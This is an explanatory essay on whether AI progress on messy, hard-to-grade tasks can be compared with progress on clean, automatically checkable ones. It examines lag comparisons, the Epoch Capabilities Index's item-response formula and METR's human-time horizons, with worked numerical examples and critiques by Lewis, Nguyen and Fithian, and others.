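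With 100 independent tasks of each kind, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points. Messy tasks in the example gain about 2.2 points a month and clean tasks 3.3, so an error of five points shifts the date by about 2.3 months on the messy curve and 1.5 on the clean one. If the errors are independent, the lag between the curves at 50% has a standard error of roughly 2.7 months. The growth in that lag from 30% to 70% has a standard error of about 3.5 months, so growth of six months would be suggestive at best. Using 400 tasks of each kind would halve these errors. Near a floor, the curves are flat, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in the date.

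### When 50% means two different things

The horizontal method assumes that equal performance reflects the same underlying state. Loftus thought this assumption would probably fail if one group had learned a list by forming mental images and the other by repeating it, since two people who recall the same number of words might then have quite different memories of them. The assumption is even more doubtful for clean and messy tasks, because they are different tests.

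Suppose a single general ability drives success on both kinds of task, models gain it at a steady pace, and the messy tasks vary more in difficulty than the clean ones. As ability rises, models then pass the clean tasks in quick succession and the messy ones more gradually, which can produce lags of exactly 6, 9 and 12 months. In this case, the success rate on messy tasks rises more slowly only because of which tasks the researchers chose.

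Grading can have a similar effect. In the next table, two judges grade the same attempts at the messy tasks, and both rank the models in the same order.

| Month | Clean tasks | Messy tasks, judge A | Messy tasks, judge B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | | |
| 6 | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 12 | 70% | 43% | 50% |
| 18 | | 57% | 70% |
| 24 | | 70% | 85% |

Judge A's grades give the original lags of 6, 9 and 12 months. Judge B is more lenient with the later models, which makes every lag 6 months and removes the rate gap. A harsher judge, who accepts 30% in month 6 and only 50% in month 24, would make the lag at the 50% level 18 months. Converting one judge's scores into another's preserves their order and changes only the scores on the messy tasks.

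As Wixted explains, the horizontal comparison still holds after a change of scale because both curves cover the same range of scores, whatever numbers the new scale assigns to it. If clean and messy scores can be rescaled separately, the ranges no longer correspond. Crossings and equal starts also lose their meaning, and only the direction of change on each kind of task remains meaningful. To use lags, researchers therefore need a reason to equate 50% on one set with 50% on the other. Matched pairs, in which a clean and a messy task share the same underlying work, are one way to get it.

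AISI's two lags don't require a common scale for clean and messy tasks. GLM-5.2 matched one closed model on narrow tasks and an older one on network attacks, and each match depends only on how models rank within one kind of test. Researchers could compare any two groups of models this way. They would learn whether one group trails further behind on messy tasks than on clean ones, but not whether the best models are improving more slowly on messy tasks than on clean ones.

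## Can a capability index put both kinds of task on one scale?

Item response theory is the usual method for comparing pupils who sat different exams. It assumes that each pupil has an ability and each question a difficulty, and that the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between the two. AI researchers have applied the same idea to benchmarks. The best-known result is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from its results on many benchmarks. Putting messy and clean benchmarks on this scale wouldn't show whether models improve more slowly on messy tasks, because the index's formula can't separate slow progress on those tasks from another property of the tests.

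### The formula

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula as

score = σ(α(C − D))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α (alpha) is the benchmark's discrimination, or how steeply scores on it rise with capability. The link function is the logistic curve, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The log-odds of the expected score are α(*C* − *D*), which is linear in capability.

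A benchmark's discrimination, α, depends largely on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. The more they vary, the more slowly the score climbs and the lower α is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty: WeirdML, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

| | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
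| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected score at index 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at index 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at index 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the best models would take about two and a half years to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about eleven months on ARC-AGI. The times differ, even though the rate of progress on the index is the same, because ARC-AGI scores rise more with each index point. Someone who saw only the benchmark scores might conclude that AI was improving more slowly at the kind of work WeirdML tests.

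### How models link the benchmarks

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and every discrimination at one, then adjusts them together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. It doesn't use release dates or computing power. The current version draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and also gives a range of plausible values for each number.

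An index can link two benchmarks through models that have scores on both. Suppose two tests both have a discrimination of one, and model X scores 50% on the first and 27% on the second. The second test is then one unit harder. Suppose model Y, tested only on the second, scores 73%. Its ability is one unit above that test's difficulty and two units above X's ability, so we would expect it to score 88% on the first test. In practice, researchers also have to estimate the discriminations, so they need several models with scores on both tests.

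The fit doesn't determine the scale's unit or zero point. Multiplying every α by *k* and dividing every *C* and *D* by *k* leaves all the predicted scores the same, and so does adding a constant to every *C* and *D*. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the WinoGrande benchmark's discrimination to one and its difficulty to zero, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, the choice of scale is harmless as long as the same *k* applies to every benchmark.

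### Slow progress or low discrimination?

When two models take the same benchmark, its difficulty cancels out of the comparison. If capability rises from *C*₁ to *C*₂, the gain in log-odds is α(*C*₂ − *C*₁), so a small gain could come from a small rise in capability or from a low α. The index assumes that all benchmarks measure the same capability, so the rise in capability is the same on every benchmark and any difference in the log-odds gains must come from α. But the dispute is over whether clean and messy tasks draw on capabilities that grow at the same rate.

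The table below shows made-up scores for three generations of models, along with two descriptions that each fit the scores perfectly. The models gain half as much in log-odds per generation on messy tasks as on clean ones.

| Model | Clean score | Messy score | Description 1: one capability | Description 2: clean capability | Description 2: messy capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
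| First | 12% | 12% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 50% | 27% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 88% | 50% | 4 | 4 | 2 |

In both descriptions, the clean test measures capability *C* with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 2. In the first, the messy test also measures *C*, but with a discrimination of 0.5 and a difficulty of 4. In the second, the messy test measures a separate capability, *M*, which grows half as fast as *C*, with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 2. The predicted messy scores are identical because 0.5(*C* − 4) equals *M* − 2 whenever *M* is half of *C*. This is the earlier change of unit, with *k* = 2, applied only to the messy test.

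The same thing happens whenever the messy capability is a straight-line function of the clean one. If *M* = *a* + *bC*, then α(*M* − *D*) = α*b*(*C* − (*D* − *a*)/*b*), which is the formula for a test of *C* with discrimination α*b*. More models of the same kind or more messy tests therefore wouldn't distinguish the two descriptions, since *b* would multiply the discrimination of every messy test. Epoch AI's statistical assumptions about which discriminations are likely could favor one description even though both fit the scores equally well.

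Tests with different discriminations need different formulas for converting scores, so the table doesn't favour the second description, even though the clean scores in it start level with the messy ones and end higher.

In Lewis's example from sport, the stronger player wins more reliably in tennis than the stronger team does in football. Tennis matches may be better at separating strong players from weak ones, or elite tennis players may differ more in strength than top football teams do. The two explanations can be mathematically equivalent, so choosing between them requires evidence beyond the match results.

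The two descriptions predict the same scores on this messy test but can predict different scores on others. If α is low only because this test mixes easy and hard tasks, models might improve quickly on a messy test with a narrower mix. If messy capability instead grows more slowly, scores should rise more slowly on every messy test than on a clean test with the same spread of difficulty. To check this, researchers would have to measure the spread of difficulty without using the models' scores. METR's time horizon, which uses a closely related formula, measures difficulty by human working time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the Epoch index has no such outside measure, which lets it combine many benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret.

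### Would a separate index for messy tasks help?

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* warns that they can't show whether long-term progress is faster in one domain than in another, because the method makes them all rise at the pace of the general index. An index for messy tasks built the same way would have the same limitation.

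This follows from how Epoch AI builds an index for a single domain. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and discrimination by fitting all the benchmarks together, then holds those values fixed and recalculates the models' capabilities from their scores in that domain. Doing this with the messy scores in the table, and the discrimination of 0.5 from the first description, gives capabilities of 0, 2 and 4. These are the same as on the clean test because the discrimination, α, already accounts for the slower rise in scores. An index for messy tasks built this way would keep pace with the general one even if models were improving far more slowly at messy work.

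Fitting a separate index to the messy benchmarks doesn't solve the problem either, because the new index needs a unit. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are again set to 130 and 150, both indices will rise by 20 points between June 2024 and August 2025, however much the models improved on messy tasks.

Separate indices can show whether each trend has changed pace. Suppose an index of clean tasks speeds up from 6 points a year to 14, while an index of messy tasks keeps rising by 3. The clean trend is now 2.3 times as fast as before and the messy trend hasn't changed, and these ratios stay the same whatever unit each index uses. If the formula is right for both, progress on messy tasks has slowed relative to progress on clean ones, though we still don't know which was faster at the start.

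Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends in four measures of AI capability. Epoch AI's general index, a maths index and the logarithm of METR's time horizons all began rising faster around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The trend among reasoning models was two to three times as steep as among earlier models. The fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML, showed no speed-up. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on.

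The WeirdML results are weak evidence about messy work, because a program scores the benchmark and Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Epoch AI cautions that the three measures on which progress sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check this way.

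### Lewis's objections to the index

Lewis argues that the distances between models on the index come from its assumptions. The index assumes a logistic curve, so with a discrimination of one, a rise in score from 27% to 50% is a gain of one unit, and a rise from 27% to 88% is a gain of three. Other curves can fit the scores about as well. When Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, it explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve.

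Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem by itself, because changing the curve would alter some gaps between models but not the overall picture. The index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, so replacing scores with ranks gives a similar graph.

He worries more about the assumption that benchmark curves differ only in position and steepness. If each curve can have its own shape, the method becomes something like Mokken scaling, which gives only an ordinal scale. This seems especially relevant to clean and messy tasks. The success curve for a task that requires every step in a chain to go right has a different shape from that of a task that allows many attempts, and clean and messy tests probably contain these two kinds of task in different proportions.

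Lewis is also concerned that people design and use benchmarks to separate current models and those expected soon. Suppose progress were slowing, but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of capability than the last. Scores would still climb quickly on each new benchmark, and the trend could look steady. The formula can detect this by estimating a higher discrimination for the newer benchmarks, but only if all the benchmarks share the same curve.

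Lewis applies this to 2024, when growth in the best index score sped up by 90%, according to Epoch AI. Many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are particularly good at. If the mix of benchmarks shifts towards what new models do best, "general capability" increasingly means those skills, and the newest models seem to pull ahead faster. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards had about 1.5 times the average discrimination of older ones, or about twice when he removed a penalty that keeps the estimates small. WeirdML, a single benchmark with low discrimination, shows no speed-up, which also fits his explanation.

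Lewis says his evidence is far from conclusive. The new benchmarks may discriminate better, in which case the formula may have handled them correctly and the acceleration is real. Or older benchmarks may get low estimates because most of the tested models are recent and score near the ceiling on them. He calls his analysis ad hoc, with an arbitrary cut at 2024 and some release dates he had to look up himself. He also didn't refit the index on the earlier or later benchmarks alone.

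Epoch AI says the index is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper trend means faster progress. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in index points. Lewis quotes a result from the Rosetta Stone paper that is awkward for this view. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came out possibly twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people were more impressed by the earlier one. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump feel smaller, or that sparse data made the estimates for older models unreliable. Lewis thinks there was never a reason to expect distances on the index to match people's impressions.

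If Lewis is right about 2024, progress on clean tasks has been somewhat slower than the index suggests. That wouldn't tell us much about messy tasks, because the index contains few of them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks often lack realism and probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

### What school testers found difficult

Vertical scaling links easier and harder tests to track growth over several years. For example, ten-year-olds and twelve-year-olds sit different maths papers, and testers connect the papers through questions that appear on both. Lewis calls this the closest human parallel to the Epoch index and says it is notoriously difficult. Children's progress seems to speed up or slow down as they move through school, depending on the scaling method, and there is little evidence to show which pattern is right.

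Linking school tests across ages is hard partly because the subject changes as the children get older. Growth will look large if most of the shared questions are about fractions, which pupils learn between the two tests, and small if most are about addition, which nearly all of them already know. Linking clean and messy tasks is harder still, because the two tests cover different kinds of work from the start.

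School testers also have much better data. Lewis notes that a test of human ability may draw on hundreds of questions, each tried on thousands of people. The Epoch index has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models by his count, and most models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. The index also treats each benchmark as a single question, so MMLU, which has about 16,000 questions, contributes one average score per model. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight in the index, even though the models' answers would be the same.

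A linking question also has to be equally difficult for groups with the same overall ability. When it isn't, the question shows differential item functioning. For example, a reading passage about cricket may be easier for children who grew up with the game than for equally good readers who didn't.

With AI, the two groups could be older and newer models. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and Google's Gemma 4 31B, from April 2026, have almost the same index score (142.7 and 142.4). If the newer model did worse on messy tasks in many such pairs, success on messy tasks would have fallen behind the index over time. We might expect this if developers had trained mainly on tasks that a program can grade. But a newer model with the same score as an old frontier model is often smaller, which could also explain the result. The result also wouldn't show whether the messy tasks had become unusually hard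 for new models or the clean benchmarks unusually easy for them.

### Does one number describe a model?

A single index works well only if one underlying quantity explains most of the differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that their formula explained 71% of the variation in scores on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken.

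Factor analysis and related methods are used to find a small number of quantities that explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. Ho and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis in which Greg Burnham applied one such method, principal components, to essentially the same data. Two components explained most of the variation. The first roughly matched the general index. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because Claude models often combine strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

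Neither component separates clean tasks from messy ones, but this is poor evidence that both kinds of task depend on the same capability. An analysis of mostly clean benchmarks has little chance of finding a messy component. Even with plenty of messy tests, it would probably miss a steady difference in growth rates, because correlation doesn't measure how much each capability grows. In the second description of the made-up scores, for example, clean capability goes from 0 to 2 to 4 and messy capability from 0 to 1 to 2. The two are perfectly correlated, so one component explains both, even though clean capability grows twice as fast.

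### Ranking models and finding exceptions

An index is more reliable for ranking models than for measuring the distances between them, because the order depends much less on the curve. GPT-5.2 scores 153 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142, and their 90% intervals are far apart, so GPT-5.2 almost certainly does better on benchmarks of this kind. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, at 162.5 and 161.7, are too close to rank with confidence.

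Researchers can also use an index to find tasks that depart from the common pattern. Suppose a messy benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and a discrimination of 0.08, estimated from models that score up to 150 on the index. The formula predicts success rates of 17% for a model at 140, 31% at 150 and 50% at 160. If models at 160 succeed on only 35% of the tasks, and the shortfall is too large to be chance, success on this benchmark is no longer rising with the index as it did before. The newer models may have hit a particular obstacle in the messy tasks, or developers may have tuned them to the clean benchmarks. It would help to check which messy tasks the newer models fail, and to test the same models on clean benchmarks that developers haven't seen.

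## Can human working time serve as the common unit?

Unlike a capability index, METR's time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a skilled person, not by models' scores. People do both clean and messy work, so hours of human work could serve as a common unit, but a doubling of the horizon may not represent the same amount of progress on both. Even two sets of clean software tasks have given doubling times that differ by a factor of two.

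### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that people and AI agents can attempt under the same conditions. Its current set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. Most come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. Another 66 are single-step software tasks that take people a few seconds, and five are research-engineering tasks from RE-Bench.

METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed in 30 and 120 minutes, the task counts as 60 minutes (the square root of 30 × 120), not the 75 minutes an ordinary average would give. For the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

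Next, an AI agent attempts each task several times without human help, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets the pass mark at a human level of performance.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and *b* is how much the log-odds fall each time *t* doubles. At a 50% success rate the log-odds are zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*).

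Suppose a model succeeds on 77% of tasks that take people 16 minutes and 23% of tasks that take them 256 minutes. The log-odds are 1.2 and −1.2. Task time doubles four times between 16 and 256 minutes, so each doubling lowers the log-odds by 0.6, which is *b*. Since log₂(16) is 4, *a* is 1.2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.6. The horizon is therefore 2^(3.6/0.6) = 2⁶ = 64 minutes.

| Human time | log₂(minutes) | Log-odds | Predicted success rate |
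| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 minutes | 2 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 8 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 1,024 minutes | 10 | −2.4 | 8% |

The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes, because a success rate of 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.39. Real data points don't lie exactly on a curve, so METR chooses the *a* and *b* that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

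If a newer model has the same *b* but an *a* of 4.8, its horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, two doublings longer. If it came out eight months after the first, the doubling time is four months. METR calculates its published doubling times by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the best models' horizons against their release dates.

### Why hours look like a common unit

Time has a true zero and equal steps, so a two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task. Everything people do takes time, including work that no program can grade. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of the metric, describes METR as hoping for an "omnibenchmark" that could measure roughly any model on roughly any task.

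Scores on a test of messy work can rise slowly because models are improving slowly at that work or because the test mixes easy and hard tasks. Human time also helps researchers distinguish these two causes, which a capability index can't do. If the human times run from five minutes to 20 hours, researchers can see the mix and allow for it. Two tests with very different mixes should then give the same doubling time if models are improving equally fast on both. This works only if each doubling of human time adds as much difficulty for models on messy tasks as on clean ones.

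### Whose time, and with how much context?

METR gave issues from its own software projects to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, which was worse than the maintainers' times predicted. An agent with a one-hour horizon by the contractors' times would have a horizon of 3 to 12 minutes by the maintainers' times. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that difference equals 8 to 15 months of progress.

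METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to treat a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. This convention is reasonable for self-contained tasks, where the instructions supply nearly everything a person needs. For messy tasks, however, acquiring the context can be most of the work. An experienced lead might choose a team's next project in an afternoon because she remembers why a similar one failed, while a contractor might need six weeks of reading and interviews to choose equally well. The task's length could therefore be recorded as four hours or 240, and nothing in the task itself determines which figure to use.

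It is also hard to say where a messy task begins and ends. METR counts only work that can't easily be split up, so 1,000 one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. But most projects that last months involve other people, and METR's tasks include no interaction with other people. Writing for METR, Kwa asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon should be able to do a three-year project with a manager's normal feedback, or entirely alone. He concluded that there is no right answer based on METR's data.

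Timing also requires a decision about which attempts succeeded. In the 2025 data, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. If someone gives up after five hours, the task may well take longer than five hours, but METR leaves that attempt out. Kwa defended this by arguing that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. On a messy task, a judge would first have to decide which attempts had failed, and a stricter judge could change the task's measured length.

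Human failures can affect the measured rate of progress too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's human data to find the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than the people METR timed. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the usual 50% horizon, calculated from the same attempts over the same period, doubled every 6.8 months. People's success rates fall as tasks get longer, as models' do. If the two curves cross at a shallow angle, a small improvement in the model can move the crossing point a long way. Someone who wants to know when AI will outperform people might still prefer this measure.

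### When longer tasks aren't harder for models

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing log₂(*t*) with a rising curve, shared by all 26 AI systems, whose shape was fitted to the data. The curve was close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range were about equally hard for models on average, so a small gain in ability could raise a model's time horizon through much of the range.

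Human time still predicts AI success well across METR's full task set, but it often doesn't on other tasks. METR found a low correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that human time was a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. This is more worrying for messy work than the flat stretch in METR's data.

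A similar problem appears in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs with real prices. OpenAI found that a job's price didn't correlate with a model's success rate. Kwa, writing for METR, thought price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours and said he still didn't know why the correlation was missing. Prices may reflect something other than hours, in which case the result is weak evidence about time horizons. Even then, it shows that an outside measure of difficulty can seem sensible and still fail to predict a model's success.

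When human time only weakly predicts success, a small improvement in success rate can make the horizon grow implausibly fast. Let *b* be the fall in log-odds of success each time human time doubles. If *b* stays the same from one model to the next, the number of doublings gained is the rise in log-odds divided by *b*. Suppose the success rate on hour-long tasks goes from 50% to 60%, a rise of 0.41 in log-odds. The horizon then grows from one hour to 96 minutes if *b* is 0.6, but to about 275 hours if *b* is 0.05.

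Even a moderate difference in *b* would distort a comparison. If *b* is 0.6 on clean tasks and 0.3 on messy ones, the same rise in log-odds gives twice as many doublings on the messy tasks. *b* could easily be lower on messy tasks if success there depends more on missing context or vague goals than on length. Progress in log-odds could then be slower on messy tasks even if doubling times were equal.

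### Horizons in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. Horizons for software and screen-based computer use differed by a factor of 40 to 100, or about two years of progress if horizons double every four months. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software.

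The rates also differed, with a doubling time of about three months on a mock version of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. If a doubling meant the same thing everywhere, AI would have been improving nearly seven times as fast at competition maths as at driving. But METR had less detailed data for many of these benchmarks than for its own tasks, and warned that any single result was fairly noisy. It put more trust in the overall pattern of exponential growth.

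A critic quoted on the news site Transformer doubts that the agreement between domains shows much. The critic argues that the same errors could affect every trend, because annotators guessed many of the human times and developers aggressively train their models for all of these benchmarks. This objection most weakens the use of the study to confirm METR's original result. The study is still good evidence that the level of the horizon depends heavily on the kind of work, since errors in guessed times would have to be enormous to explain a 40-fold gap.

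### How large are the estimation errors?

Even on METR's own tasks, many of the human times are estimates. METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks, because nobody had attempted them or too few people had succeeded. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five.

Alexander Barry studied these errors in a March 2026 note for METR. He estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates within a factor of four. He also tried other ways of fitting the curve. ErnestScribbler's November reanalysis instead carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and doubling times.

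| Source of error | Effect on 50% horizons | Estimated by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of tasks | often a factor of 2 either way | METR |
| Shape of the success curve | up to 35% lower for recent models | METR |
| Random error in human times | perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% | METR |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | usually 5–10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | METR |
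| Counting people's failed attempts | 28–47% higher | ErnestScribbler |
| Systematic error as large as the spread between people | a factor of 2.3 either way | ErnestScribbler |

In one check, Barry edited the data so that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Messy tasks could make this worse, because a model might fail a one-minute question whose answer depends on a conversation it had no access to, and that failure could lengthen its estimated horizon.

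The errors are largest near the long end of the task set. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours with this set are unreliable, and Kinniment and colleagues have since used newer, harder tasks to measure horizons of up to 27 hours. The middle of the range also had few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the best models' horizons moved from one hour to four in 2025, and only 14 tasks fell in that range. One or two extra successes there could noticeably lengthen a horizon.

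Doubling times are much less sensitive to these errors. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, they changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every human time is 2.3 times too long, every horizon is also 2.3 times too long, and the trend on a logarithmic graph shifts without changing slope.

An error that grows with task length changes the slope, but probably not by much on METR's tasks. Kwa, writing for METR, noted that the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If METR had increasingly overstated the lengths of longer tasks, reaching a factor of two for the longest relative to the shortest, the true range would be 12.3 doublings, and METR would have counted about 8% too many.

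Some doubts remain even about the doubling time. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that a systematic error in the long tasks, most of which were not timed, could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, and asked METR for the data. If it had, those tasks would look too short.

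### Why robust doubling times may still not be comparable

A doubling time can pass every check on one set of tasks and still not be comparable with the doubling time on another. Suppose the method used to time messy tasks gives the square of the number of hours that the method for clean tasks would give. A task of two hours becomes four, and a task of four hours becomes 16, so each doubling by the clean method counts as two by the messy method. The messy trend would look just as straight, and removing tasks or adding random error to the times wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same distortion applies to the whole set.

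Differences in context can change how fast a model's time horizon appears to grow. Suppose maintainers finish one task in 4 minutes and another in 36 minutes, while contractors take one hour and three hours. The contractors take 15 times as long on the first task and five times as long on the second, both within the range METR found. If a model's horizon rises from the first task to the second, it grows ninefold by the maintainers' times but threefold by the contractors', which is twice as many doublings by the maintainers' times. These tasks are hypothetical because METR didn't report how the ratio varies with task length.

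Something similar may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of well-specified coding problems that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on it, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. They suggest this may be because the human times for SWE-bench Verified are annotators' estimates for people who know the code, which may understate how long contractors would take, especially on the easier problems. If so, the way researchers measured human time produced a twofold difference in rates between two sets of clean tasks. Many forecasters would consider a gap that large between clean and messy work very important.

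Changing some of the tasks also changes the measured rate of progress. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the confidence intervals overlapped and the two versions didn't include exactly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If the doubling time were 25% longer on messy tasks than on clean ones, that difference would be no larger than the one between these two versions.

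Messy tasks are expensive to build and time, so a messy set will probably cover a narrower range of lengths, which makes its estimated doubling time more sensitive to errors in those lengths. A set that runs from 30 minutes to eight hours spans only four doublings. If researchers overstate task lengths by a factor that grows to two for the longest tasks, the true range is only three, and they count a third too many doublings. The same error would have a quarter of the effect on METR's wider range. Splitting one set by messiness, as METR did, avoids some of these problems because all the human times come from the same method.

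### Does human time grow exponentially with difficulty?

Lewis suggests instead that horizons grow exponentially because the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them. An adult answers a times-table question much faster than a child who hasn't learned the table. The same adult might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics can answer quickly, but few people would conclude that the student is thousands of times better at maths. Research on how long people take to answer test questions also tends to find that times spread out on a logarithmic scale, and that more able people are faster by a constant factor.

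If Lewis is right, steady gains in ability will double a model's horizon at equal intervals. The exponential growth then comes from how human time relates to difficulty, and AI ability may be improving at a steady pace. He finds that each doubling on METR's tasks corresponds to about six percentage points of overall score. He also points out that the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) is larger in minutes than all earlier progress combined, but it is only 1.3 doublings, which seems a more sensible description of one new model version.

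*How to game the METR plot* raised a related worry, that METR's choice of a logistic curve might almost guarantee an exponential trend. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that many other curves give the same trend. The employee argued that it arises because the tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length and models' overall scores rise at a roughly steady rate. It also matters that models consistently find longer tasks harder, which METR observed and didn't assume. This answers the objection about the curve but is compatible with Lewis's view that a doubling represents a modest and fairly constant gain in ability.

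Lewis's argument makes doublings of human time a better unit than minutes, but they can be used to compare clean and messy tasks only if human time grows with difficulty at the same rate on both. A harder programming problem usually takes longer because the programmer keeps working until the tests pass, whereas a harder choice between research projects may still take a week but turn out badly more often. On tasks like this, extra difficulty lowers the quality of people's work without adding much to the time they spend.

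One way around this is to fix the time and measure the quality. METR does so for the RE-Bench tasks, all of which it rates at eight hours. A model succeeds if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Researchers could score a messy task the same way, by asking whether a model's plan is as good as the plans people produce in a week. Someone would have to judge the plans, and the pass mark would depend on who wrote the human ones.

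Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's graph may show something close to an ability score, labelled in minutes, and so measure human time less directly than its axis suggests. Their statistical model estimates an ability for each AI system before converting it into minutes. When they put these abilities on the same scale as METR's graph, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. An ability score can still help track progress on METR's tasks, but its units have no fixed size across different sets of tasks.

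### What METR defends

METR's own claims are narrower than many of the conclusions people draw from its graph. In January 2026, Kwa defended the method for inferring the rate of improvement on software and research tasks, because horizons there range over several orders of magnitude. He thought the paper's most important numbers were the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the year, 2030, when horizons would reach a month of work if the trend continued. He put little weight on the exact horizon of any one model. Horizons have since grown much faster than the long-run trend.

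A good fit to past results isn't enough to justify extrapolation. Jonas Moss showed in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that four reasonable models fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts. If time horizons aren't growing exponentially, their doubling time changes as they lengthen, so a comparison between clean and messy tasks may depend on which part of each curve researchers have observed.

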